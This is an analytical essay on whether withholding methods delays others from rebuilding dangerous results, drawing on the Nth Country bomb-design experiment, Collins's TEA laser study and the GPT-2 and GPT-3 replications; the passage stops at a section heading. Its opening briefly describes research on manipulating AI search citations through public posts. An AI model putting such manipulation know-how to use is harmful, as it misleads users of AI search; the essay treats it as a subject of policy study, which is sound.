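# Reconstructing withheld methods from high-level descriptions of dangerous results

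## What can be withheld, and the argument that knowing it works is enough

Researchers who worry that others will misuse a discovery sometimes publish the result but withhold the method. In October 2026, for example, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* measured how fragile AI search is, meaning services in which a chatbot answers questions and cites web pages. The paper covers high-value targets for manipulation and the effects of platform choice and the volume of posts. It withholds its templates for generating content and any other tool that would directly make misuse easier. The paper defends publishing the rest partly on the grounds that firms already sell this kind of manipulation and that defenders need the figures more than manipulators do. A would-be manipulator who reads it still learns that the manipulation works and roughly which factors matter. It is unclear how much the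 missing templates would slow that reader down, if at all.

The paper is a high-level description, which is a public account of what researchers did and how well it worked, without the details needed to repeat it directly. Withheld detail is anything the researchers had and left out. A reconstruction is a method that an outsider builds without that detail and that matches the published result. The delay is the time from the high-level description to the first reconstruction of comparable quality.

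People also withhold details of methods for reasons other than fear of misuse. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) tests a detector of new research topics, and the company Loxyn keeps the detector's specification private for commercial reasons. Other methods simply haven't been published when outsiders start to copy them. Someone trying to rebuild a method faces much the same gap in information whatever the reason for it, so these cases are also evidence on whether withholding works, though a commercial rival may have more money and skill than a malicious rebuilder.

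### What authors can disclose or leave out

Most of the modern cases involve machine learning, in which a program called a model learns a task from examples. Training adjusts numbers called weights, of which a large model has billions. Running the model requires both its weights and its code. The table lists what authors can disclose about such work, from most general to most specific.

| Item | What it is | What a rebuilder without it has to do |
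|---|---|---|
| Existence of the result | The bare fact that someone has achieved it | Decide whether the goal is attainable at all |
| Measured quality | A score on a benchmark (a standard test) or some other figure | Guess how good is good enough |
| Outline of the method | The main idea and the components, in words or a diagram | Search among rival approaches |
| Pseudocode | A step-by-step description of an algorithm, close to code but impossible to run | Work out the steps and their order |
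| Hyperparameters | Settings the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) | Find workable settings through repeated training runs |
| Data | The examples the model learns from | Collect and clean a substitute |
| Code | The programs that train, run and test the model | Write and debug new ones |
| Prompts | The written instructions that steer a trained model | Try wordings until one works |
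| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | Pay for the training again |

The order is only a rough ranking. Someone who has a model's weights and the code to run them can use the model without seeing its training data. A method that only steers someone else's model has no weights of its own, so the prompts may be most of what can be withheld. Even complete disclosure leaves out tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners have but papers do not include.

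Authors also choose who sees each item, and when. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels: full public release; public release with the sensitive prompts, weights or attack details removed; sharing with vetted outsiders; and delayed release. Under delayed release, authors can withhold an item for years, but they still announce immediately that they are restricting it and why.

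Companies do something similar by default. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers' openness, found them most opaque about training data, training compute (the processing power used in training), and the use and impact of their models after release. They tended to disclose evaluations of their models' capabilities. So the usual high-level description of a commercial model contains the first two items in the table and little of the rest.

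Code, model weights and scientific insight each help different actors. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that published code helps less capable actors most, because highly capable ones could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help those who cannot afford the training. The insight helps highly capable actors who would not quite have reached it alone. For any item, publication most helps actors in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it. If that is right, publishing the insight and withholding the code holds back the part that the strongest adversaries need least.

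### The existence-proof argument

A broader objection to withholding details is that the first item in the table already gives away most of what matters. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made this argument about the atomic bomb in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of his book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He wrote that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer "is already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". He thought the only secret worth keeping was that a bomb was possible, and the United States gave that away by using it. The fifty per cent is a figure of speech and not a measurement. The idea behind it is called the existence proof, which is public knowledge that someone has achieved a result and that others therefore can.

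The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the terms now used for this in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom separates data hazards, where the danger lies in specific data such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a weapon's blueprint, from idea hazards, where a general idea creates the risk even without a detailed specification. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a "suitably prepared developer" needs, since "the details can be figured out", and sometimes a demonstration alone helps imitators. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) applies the data-hazard category to machine learning models, training data and code. Withholding these reduces the data hazard but not the idea hazard, which it may slightly worsen because, as Bostrom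 points out, an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

How a high-level description helps a rebuilder comes down to three steps.

First, knowing that something worked removes doubt about whether to try it. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, some scientists on the bomb project argued in 1945 that if the United States never dropped the bomb, even as an experiment, other countries might assume the project had failed and not try to build one. Opponents replied that the secret would get out and that somebody had to account for two billion dollars. Doubt also holds back small projects, and a public demonstration removes it. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of a scammer who sees the use of voice cloning, the imitation of a particular person's voice by AI, but has to persuade a superior that it works well enough to justify the cost.

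Second, the outline shortens the list of approaches to try. Bostrom describes an adversary as facing "a vast search task", and anything that points to the promising part of the field saves work.

The third step, checking an attempt against the published target, is easier to overlook. The target is a reported figure or test, and the rebuilder uses it to decide when to stop. A team that scores well below the published figure knows that its version lacks something. Without the figure, it cannot tell a bug from the natural limit of the method. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* leaves out the results for each component of its detector, as well as the specification, partly because those results "would offer a target for rebuilding it".

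### What each step is worth

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose a team has 20 candidate approaches, each costing $100,000 to try, and success would bring a prize worth $5 million. If the goal is attainable, exactly one approach works. Trying them in random order, the team finds it after 10.5 trials on average, for $1.05 million, and comes out $3.95 million ahead. If the goal is unattainable, the team runs through all 20 and loses $2 million. In general, with probability p that the goal is attainable, n approaches, a cost c per trial and a prize V, the expected value of the search is

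p × (V − c(n + 1)/2) − (1 − p) × cn

At a 10% prior (the team's probability before any announcement), this comes to about −$1.4 million, so the team should stay out. Trying a few approaches and then quitting would also lose money on average. The first trial costs $100,000 and has a 0.5% chance of winning $5 million, which is worth $25,000, and later trials are only slightly better.

Suppose a rival announces success and says nothing else. If the team believes it, p rises to 1 and the expected value rises to $3.95 million. If the rival also publishes an outline that rules out half of the list, the average search drops to 5.5 trials and the expected value rises by only another $0.5 million, to $4.45 million. The announcement alone accounts for nearly all of the gain and makes a previously unjustified project clearly worth funding.

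These sums assume that the team always recognises the working approach when trying it. If the team would wrongly discard that approach half the time without a published target, the search is worth just under $1 million even after the announcement (half of $3.95 million, less half of $2 million). A target that prevents this mistake is worth about $3 million, six times as much as the outline.

So far the example favours Wiener. But it depends heavily on two of the inputs, and changing either one undoes the conclusion.

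One is the team's prior. A team that already gives the goal a 90% chance has an expected value of about $3.36 million before any announcement, and the announcement adds only $0.6 million. With these costs, the break-even prior is about 34%. A team above that would have started anyway, and news of success only makes it more confident, so the existence proof matters most when the result is a surprise.

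The other is the length of the list. With 2,000 approaches instead of 20, the average search takes about 1,000 trials and costs $100 million, for a prize of $5 million. Even certainty that an answer exists does not make that search worthwhile. It pays only if something cuts the list to fewer than 99 candidates. The outline, pseudocode or hyperparameters could do that, so authors should think hardest about whether to release them. Long lists are common in machine learning, where six settings with four plausible values each make 4,096 combinations. Real teams do not search blindly, however. A version that half works gives hints about what to change next, so the example, in which a failed trial rules out only itself, overstates the cost for anyone skilled enough to read those hints.

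In the example, the team also has the money and people to run every trial, which rebuilders often lack. Face2Face is a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in video in real time. Everyone who cared knew that it worked, but Ovadya and Whittlestone noted in 2019 that it had existed for three years without anyone developing it into an easy-to-use product.

### Measuring the delay

Withholding a method, if it achieves anything, delays its reconstruction. The delay runs from the high-level description to the first reconstruction, so its length depends on what counts as a reconstruction. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, examines GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI described in May 2020 without releasing its weights. DeepMind had a better model after 7 months, but the first successful attempt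 that explicitly set out to replicate GPT-3, by Meta, came after 23 months. Cottier counts a model as a replication only if it has the same architecture, is trained from scratch, and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. Which figure matters depends on whether the worry is about GPT-3 itself or about any model as capable.

Another problem with the 7 months is that outsiders could not see the delay at the time. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held back its paper for nine months after it could have been ready, and a malicious rebuilder might never publish. The delay in the public record is therefore an upper limit on the true delay, which may be much shorter.

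Withholding also delays some actors more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models delay as the time until a given actor can first use an adequate substitute, whether through independent development, theft, a leak, access bought through an intermediary, or a competitor's release. Withholding then delays only the actors who lack other routes. In the model's baseline, which uses assumed values rather than measurements, sophisticated adversaries need 1.05 years on average and defenders need 1.43, so restriction delays defenders longer. Commey's definition of delay is also broader than the time to reconstruct a method, because it includes routes, such as theft, that require no reconstruction.

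To judge what withholding a method achieved, we need to know how soon others would have got there anyway, which even a well-measured delay does not tell us. If a reconstruction took two years because the computers were expensive, publishing the code might have saved very little of that time. If three other groups were about to find the same result independently, the announcement itself changed little. For example, Wiener recalled that an integral equation of a type he had helped to solve came up in three separate military projects during the war. Because secrecy kept the projects apart, it took the equivalent of three independent discoveries to get the result to all of them, which delayed the work by six months to a year and probably more. He could estimate this delay only because he knew about all three projects.

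People outside a project rarely have that view, and even insiders may not. Henry Smyth wrote the official account of the bomb project in 1945. Looking back on it in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), he judged it "quite impossible to estimate" how much other countries' weapons programmes owed to published information or to spying. He guessed that neither mattered much compared with the basic principles and the certainty of success.

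In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier used three methods to estimate when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3 if OpenAI had not announced one. The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, or to July 2020 with an allowance for unusually large projects. An offhand remark by one researcher suggested May 2021. Cottier weighted these dates by judgment and concluded that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months early, with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. Cottier's best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. Cottier could not tell whether the cause was inside information, the paper, or the excitement after people began to show what the model could do.

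## Two tests from before AI: bomb design and laser building

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment that comes close to testing Wiener's claim about the atomic bomb. The laboratory asked a few physicists who had never worked on weapons to design a bomb from public information, and it considered the result a success. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of British laboratories trying to copy a new Canadian laser, a far simpler device than a bomb. The British scientists also knew the device worked and had papers to read, but nobody Collins spoke to had built one from the papers alone.

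### The Nth Country Experiment

American analysts in the early 1960s called the spread of nuclear weapons to more states the "Nth country problem", and Livermore named its experiment after it. The fullest account is *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), edited by James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began working on the experiment half-time in May 1964, fresh from their PhDs. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three were experimental physicists from other fields, and Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics.

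Their task was to design an explosive with a militarily significant yield. They could read anything unclassified and ask for computing and technical help, but they had to submit every request in writing to a committee of laboratory staff, so that no one's reaction could give them a hint. The committee also acted as the imaginary country's support staff, giving the physicists hypothetical results for experiments they proposed. The physicists had to assume that their country could make any material in any shape, which took manufacturing and procurement out of the exercise.

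Dobson and Selden mostly read literature on shock waves, explosives, nuclear physics and reactors published since 1945. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, they later told journalists that they had also used a 1960 report on the spread of nuclear weapons and unclassified reports in Livermore's library.

The laboratory had planned for one year. The physicists completed their first design in December 1965 and their final one in September 1966, and the experiment ended with a hypothetical test in April 1967. Because they mostly worked part-time, the total effort was only three person-years. The task probably required even less. They had picked the harder of the two known types of fission bomb, partly because it appealed to them more, and they thought they could have finished the other much sooner. They also wrote that they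 would have submitted an earlier version if they had known how long the last phase would take. However, these were unusually good physicists. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and put these three in the top quarter of American PhD physicists.

Nobody built the bomb, so judgments of the design rest on calculation. Two Livermore weapons physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked it with computer programs the designers did not have. Their results disagreed with some of the designers' figures, and they thought the designers' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Dobson recalled that Frank nevertheless told him, after the final briefing at Livermore, that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The Nuclear Museum still describes the results as unknown and notes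 that heavy redaction leaves the critique ambiguous. The public evidence of success is therefore largely officials' summary statements and participants' recollections.

The Department of Energy has released the report with the main conclusions, most of the design and much of the technical appendices blacked out. It also withholds the whole bibliography, although every item in it was public. That makes sense if the danger lies in the selection, since a list of the public documents that were enough to design a bomb would save a newcomer much of the search. The laboratory was similarly restrictive in 1967. Frank told his audiences that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified, that the physicists had used only open sources and that they had succeeded. Livermore thus disclosed a second existence proof, which showed that a bomb could be designed without access to secrets.

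This gives Wiener some support. The three physicists listed the knowledge that a bomb could be built as an advantage they had over wartime Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. But they also listed the published literature, and no comparison group worked without either. They also produced their design inside a weapons laboratory, where they kept a log of possible leaks. One entry was a colleague's odd paperweight, which made them speculate but which they decided not to ask about. None of the leaks they described seems to have helped much. The committee's hypothetical test results look more important, because a real newcomer would have had to run those experiments.

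### Collins and the TEA laser

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser is a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, when nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. The laboratory had run its first version in 1968 and kept it classified for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

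Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that by the summer of 1971 had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Two were government laboratories and five were university departments. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

Most of the British scientists had first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. A journal article followed in June 1970, and about thirteen papers citing it then appeared each quarter. Some people also had preprints and internal reports. Several tried to build a laser from this material, and all of them failed. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser, and one visit was often not enough. Collins mapped twelve useful transfers of information, four of which involved someone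 moving to another laboratory for a long period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

Part of the explanation is that laboratories withheld details out of rivalry, not fear of misuse. Scientists published the early articles mainly to claim priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. They could withhold information and still appear open because the visitors did not know what to ask.

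Often, though, the builders themselves did not know what mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (its resistance to rapid changes in current). People then thought this was insignificant, and he knew otherwise only from experience. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave a similar example. Someone who has seen a working TEA laser builds a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone with only the circuit diagram follows it just as correctly but puts the capacitor on the bench, which makes the connecting lead too long, and the laser does not work.

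A builder can also be wrong about which details need care. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossibly difficult. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of those lasers worked. Collins estimated that the lack of contact between the British groups had wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

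This is what the chemist Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. People have not put it into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot, so documents alone do not pass it on. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which people learn by trying while someone helps. The capacitor is a milder case, because anybody could write down the correct length of the lead once they knew it mattered. A rebuilder can find a missing fact by experiment but may need long practice to acquire a skill.

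*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a measurement on sapphire that Russian physicists made about twenty years before anyone in the West managed to repeat it, in the summer of 1999. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

His laser study is small, and he acknowledged that he chose a favourable case, because few people in a new experimental field have picked up the relevant skills during their training. He also thought it possible to build the laser without help. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so strong groups might have reinvented the laser largely on their own.

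### Does bomb design need tacit knowledge too?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied Collins's idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argued that designing a bomb also depends on skill that passes from person to person. If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for a couple of generations, that skill might die out, and anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to partly reinvent it, even with the old diagrams.

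MacKenzie and Spinardi start with how much the first designers underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering that the physicists had expected to be simple. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The designers said that a newcomer took five years to become useful, and that computer models still left a good deal to judgment. One had tried to write all of this down in a classified textbook but gave up.

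The history of copying is harder to interpret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb, far more than a high-level description. The Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, said that his people had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. But the Soviet Union also had to build an entire nuclear industry in those years, so tacit knowledge accounts for only some of that time. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed even though its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. But Livermore had deliberately chosen a different kind of design, which could also explain the failures.

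MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weak points in their argument. Their interviewees had a motive to stress judgment, because the need for it was an argument against a ban on nuclear testing. As far as is known, every other country's first test worked, which counts against the view that the skill can only be passed on in person. They also concede that people in later programmes know roughly how hard the task is, that civil nuclear power and conventional weapons work supply some of the same skills, and that a crude bomb might be easier to make.

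Later writers mostly accept that the skill matters but doubt that lacking it stops anyone. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" and not a show stopper. A programme without it fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer. He adds that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit for ever. Each laboratory at first needed a technician with "golden hands" to run the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, and now laboratories buy a machine for it.

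*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how a programme recovered missing knowledge. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, which enrich uranium, but many of the machines destroyed themselves. The engineers lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work before they traced the failures to a small lapse in how technicians handled the parts.

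### A design on paper and a device that works

Under the rule about materials and shapes, the Livermore physicists did not have to build their device, which is the step at which the British laboratories kept failing. Most of the seven laboratories could probably have produced a credible drawing of a TEA laser if Collins had asked for one. If the Livermore physicists had been made to build their bomb, they would have met the practical problems that occupied so much of the staff at Los Alamos. They would also have needed plutonium, and an estimate in the report put the cost of a plant to produce it at about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run. Frank told his audiences that most technical people would find understanding much harder to transfer than a set of blueprints.

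The two results are compatible. Both groups knew the goal was attainable and had relevant literature to read. With time, that was enough for able people to work out a plausible design, but not enough to get even a cheap device working when its builders could not see why it had failed.

For software, Livermore's assumption about manufacturing is nearly true, because a program can be run as soon as it is written. A team that can work out a withheld method from the paper and the surrounding literature therefore has most of what it needs, and withholding the code delays the team by the time it takes to write and debug a replacement. The exceptions are data and computing power, which the team must still obtain, as a bomb builder must obtain plutonium.

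Software also has details like the capacitor lead, such as a setting that the original authors never thought to mention, but testing them can take much less time. Suppose a rebuilder suspects ten details and has to test each one separately. The tests would take up to thirty weeks for a laser that takes three weeks to rebuild, but at most ten hours for a program that runs in an hour, or one hour on ten computers. AI agents can now do some of this trial and error unattended. If the method works only in a training run that takes months and costs millions of dollars, the rebuilder faces the same slow testing as the British laboratories, unless smaller runs reveal the same faults.

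Copying code also transfers tacit knowledge in a way that copying hardware does not. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy did not work and the group gave up. A copied program is identical to the original, so it includes even the choices whose importance its authors never noticed. Releasing code may therefore reveal more than its authors realise, and withholding it keeps back more than a few paragraphs of method.

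Authors who withhold details can still give them away in conversation. Collins mentions an unusually thorough later article on the TEA laser, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group that wanted to build from it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call it changed the electrode material. An author who withholds code for fear of misuse, then helps a stranger by email to find out why a rebuild fails, may be supplying what the stranger could not have learned from reading.

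## GPT-2 and GPT-3: rebuilding language models whose weights were withheld

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it, and refused to release the full version for fear of misuse. About six months later two master's students at Brown University published a rebuilt model of the same size, weights included, which they reported to be roughly as good. An undergraduate in Munich had already trained another, but it was much worse. None of the three had experience with models of this kind. GPT-3, which OpenAI described and withheld in 2020, took far longer to rebuild, mostly because of the cost of computing. Its paper described more of the method, but for two years only well-funded companies and their partners seem to have matched the model.

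### What OpenAI published in 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2 as a transformer, the standard neural-network design for language, with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). It was trained only to predict the next word, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI selected the pages by following Reddit links that had earned at least three "karma" points from other users. The announcement also gave GPT-2's scores on standard language tests next to the previous records.

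OpenAI withheld GPT-2's dataset and training code, and released the weights of only the smallest of its four versions. It also published a technical paper and the code for generating text, so outsiders had a small working model to copy. OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the large model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, for example in misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

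OpenAI released the larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. The February model had 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million). A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. In May OpenAI also published a sample of the training text and a large collection of outputs from all four models, to help researchers study and detect machine-written text. It justified the May release partly by saying that many others could already train something similar, so outsiders' progress was affecting its release schedule within three months.

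### Leahy's reconstruction

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described his attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* in June 2019. He trained the model for about a week, with interruptions, on a large cluster of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. He said the cluster was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. Google lent him the cluster through a research programme and asked for no formal qualifications. He worked about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and spent €600–800 on other cloud services.

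Leahy planned to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI then helped him test it. In an *Addendum* he conceded that the model matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed significantly worse. The table shows the results as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

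| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

He doubted that his model was as dangerous a text generator as even OpenAI's smallest version.

The gap probably comes from the training settings or the data. Hardware does not explain it, and the architecture probably doesn't either, since OpenAI had released code for the small version. Leahy did not know how OpenAI had used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) or how it had varied the learning rate over time. He also used a different optimiser, the rule that turns the model's errors into weight updates. Adam, the usual choice, needed more memory than he had, so he used Adafactor, which needs less. The two scale their updates differently, so a learning rate that suits one can be a poor choice for the other.

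He scraped newer links than OpenAI had and extracted the text with different tools. The paper did not explain how OpenAI joined separate documents into a continuous stream, so he guessed. He also added an idea of his own, drawing only on texts of at least 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) 70% of the time.

All these changes went into one training run, and Leahy never reported a second run with any of them corrected, so nobody has confirmed the cause. He believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix. If he was right, making up for the missing details would have taken him perhaps another week or two on borrowed hardware. But he decided against continuing the work or releasing the model, partly because someone could have used it as a shortcut to a better one.

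Leahy had not noticed the gap himself. OpenAI's scores were public, but his test code contained errors and he had let training text get into the test set, which makes a model look better than it is. He went ahead because he had as much hardware as OpenAI and had made his code as close to the paper as he could. Published scores only help a rebuilder who can measure his own model against them correctly. Leahy needed the original authors' help to do that, much as some of the laser builders needed to telephone the people whose article they were following.

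### OpenGPT-2

In *OpenGPT-2*, the Brown students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen and their colleagues describe starting from the code for Grover, a similar model that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built to study machine-written fake news. They changed Grover's training objective to match GPT-2's and left its hyperparameters almost unchanged.

The dataset took more work. The students began with a public archive of Reddit posts and collected the links that had more than three upvotes. They removed Wikipedia, because several of the standard tests draw on it, along with video and other files unlikely to contain usable text. They then extracted the text, kept only English pages, and dropped near-duplicates and anything under 128 tokens. OpenAI had published little about its own cleaning, so they could not tell whether their rules matched. At least one rule differed,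 since the sample that OpenAI released contained documents as short as 40 tokens, but the students had put their dataset together before they could use the sample. They tried several times to ask OpenAI about the model and its evaluation, without success.

Even so, they reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They valued the cloud computing at about $50,000, though Google provided it for them too. They noted that slower hardware would have been much cheaper.

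The Brown model used neither OpenAI's data nor its exact settings, so neither was essential. Gokaslan and Cohen had a complete set of settings that another group had already made work on a similar amount of text, whereas Leahy put his together himself. His model probably fell short because of a bad combination of settings or a fault in how he fed in the data, not because he lacked some particular secret of OpenAI's.

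Similar perplexity, the usual target, doesn't prove that two models are equally good, though. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas compares OpenAI's released weights with his own GPT-2-style models. Three of his models were better than OpenAI's smallest version at predicting test text, but all three were worse after further training to follow instructions. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the best of them scored about 21 out of 100 and OpenAI's scored 26. Thomas found and fixed a bug in the test, but the gap remained, and he had not yet explained it.

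Gokaslan and colleagues gave two main reasons for releasing their weights. The first was that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate, and they took their own success as evidence that an "overwhelming number" of others could do it. The second was that such models were the best available means of countering machine-written text, as the Grover team had found. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, concludes more narrowly that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. The need for computing power matters because Google had supplied the hardware for both reconstructions. A spammer would have had to pay up to $50,000 or persuade Google to lend the hardware, which, going by Leahy's account, might not have been difficult.

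Releasing the model also made the next attempt easier. *AI's Robin Hood* (Brook, 2025), a profile of Gokaslan, reports that people have downloaded the rebuilt dataset more than 4 million times. They did not need to repeat the scraping and cleaning.

The delay for GPT-2 was about six months, measured to the Brown release. But OpenAI reported in August 2019 that it had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated the model. Some developers who could train large models chose not to publish them. The AI company Hugging Face and the Grover team, for example, both withheld their largest versions and adopted staged releases like OpenAI's. Outsiders therefore had the ability before the six months were up, and part of the delay came from restraint. Such restraint suited OpenAI's aim of gaining time for discussion, but it does not protect against someone who means harm.

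### GPT-3: a detailed paper and an expensive model

OpenAI published far more detail about how it built GPT-3 than it had for GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists the number of layers, their width, the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update) for eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest has 96 layers, and OpenAI trained it with a learning rate of 0.00006 and batches of 3.2 million tokens. Each version trained on 300 billion tokens. OpenAI withheld the weights and the training code but let customers use the model over the internet, which let it monitor their use.

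The published figures are enough to work out how much computing a copy would need. Training a model like this takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so for GPT-3

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Detailed instructions for building GPT-3 were little use to someone who could not afford the work. In the Rethink Priorities case studies, Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million (90% confidence interval $5 million to $33 million), and that preliminary experiments and other trial and error brought the total to about $49 million.

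Meta's replication, OPT-175B, came 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the project took only 78 days, and the paper came out about four months after training ended, so about 16 months had passed before Meta began. Waiting also made the job cheaper, because newer chips were up to six times as efficient and more of the necessary software and know-how had become public. Meta spent about $6 million on computing in total and needed a core team of 11, compared with OpenAI's 25.

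Cottier ranks access to computing power as the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3 and engineering expertise as the second. In the average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. Money and skill could partly replace each other. A team with about $10 million for computing could afford some failures, and four people with two years' experience training large models might have been enough. With $2 million there was almost no room for error, and Cottier thought only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware to manage it. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to replicate GPT-3 with donated computing and got as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters.

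Cottier also tried to estimate what each published or missing item was worth to the rebuilders.

| Item | Did OpenAI publish it? | Estimated effect (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Yes | Saved 8% of the computing cost of a replication (1–20%) |
| Training code | No | Delayed EleutherAI by two months (one to six months) and Meta by two weeks (one to six weeks) |
| Dataset and the code to process it | No | Delayed EleutherAI by four weeks (one to ten weeks) |

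If EleutherAI's two delays add up, the missing code and data delayed its project, which lasted more than a year, by about three months. These estimates are the best guesses of one researcher, Cottier, who based them on a handful of cases and warns that many of the ranges span a factor of ten. They are consistent with the idea that withholding code slows weaker teams more than strong ones, since the missing code delayed Meta only a quarter as long as it delayed EleutherAI. For both, the missing code mattered much less than the cost of computing.

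DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the engineers, data and computers. In Cottier's view, they lacked only the insight that a language model on this scale would be so useful and that the gains from making models larger were so predictable. They learned this from GPT-3's success. Rethink Priorities put publicity about what GPT-3 could do first among the factors it found had sped up similar models, ahead of donated computing and open-source training software. Wiener's argument about the bomb therefore describes the leading laboratories fairly well, but not EleutherAI, which could not match GPT-3 even though it knew the model worked and had its hyperparameters.

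Some researchers concluded that the risky part was the GPT-3 paper, not the weights OpenAI withheld, because the paper showed many readers how much a model gains from more data and computing. Toby Shevlane explains in his doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, that OpenAI's release strategy assumed that the weights were the hardest part for bad actors to recreate and that the papers contained no truly novel insight. The critics mainly worried that AI would advance too fast, while OpenAI mainly worried that people would misuse the model. Withholding weights does much more to limit misuse than to slow AI progress.

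OpenAI's secrecy also became somewhat less effective as other groups published tools and data for building similar models. Meta built OPT-175B with Nvidia's open-source training software and trained it partly on text that EleutherAI had compiled. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of datasets, tools and smaller models speeds up the spread of the withheld model. Meta then let researchers apply for OPT-175B's weights, which Cottier thought would give access to a model of GPT-3's class to hundreds to thousands of people who could not have trained one.

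### The falling cost of GPT-2, and what OpenAI saw of misuse

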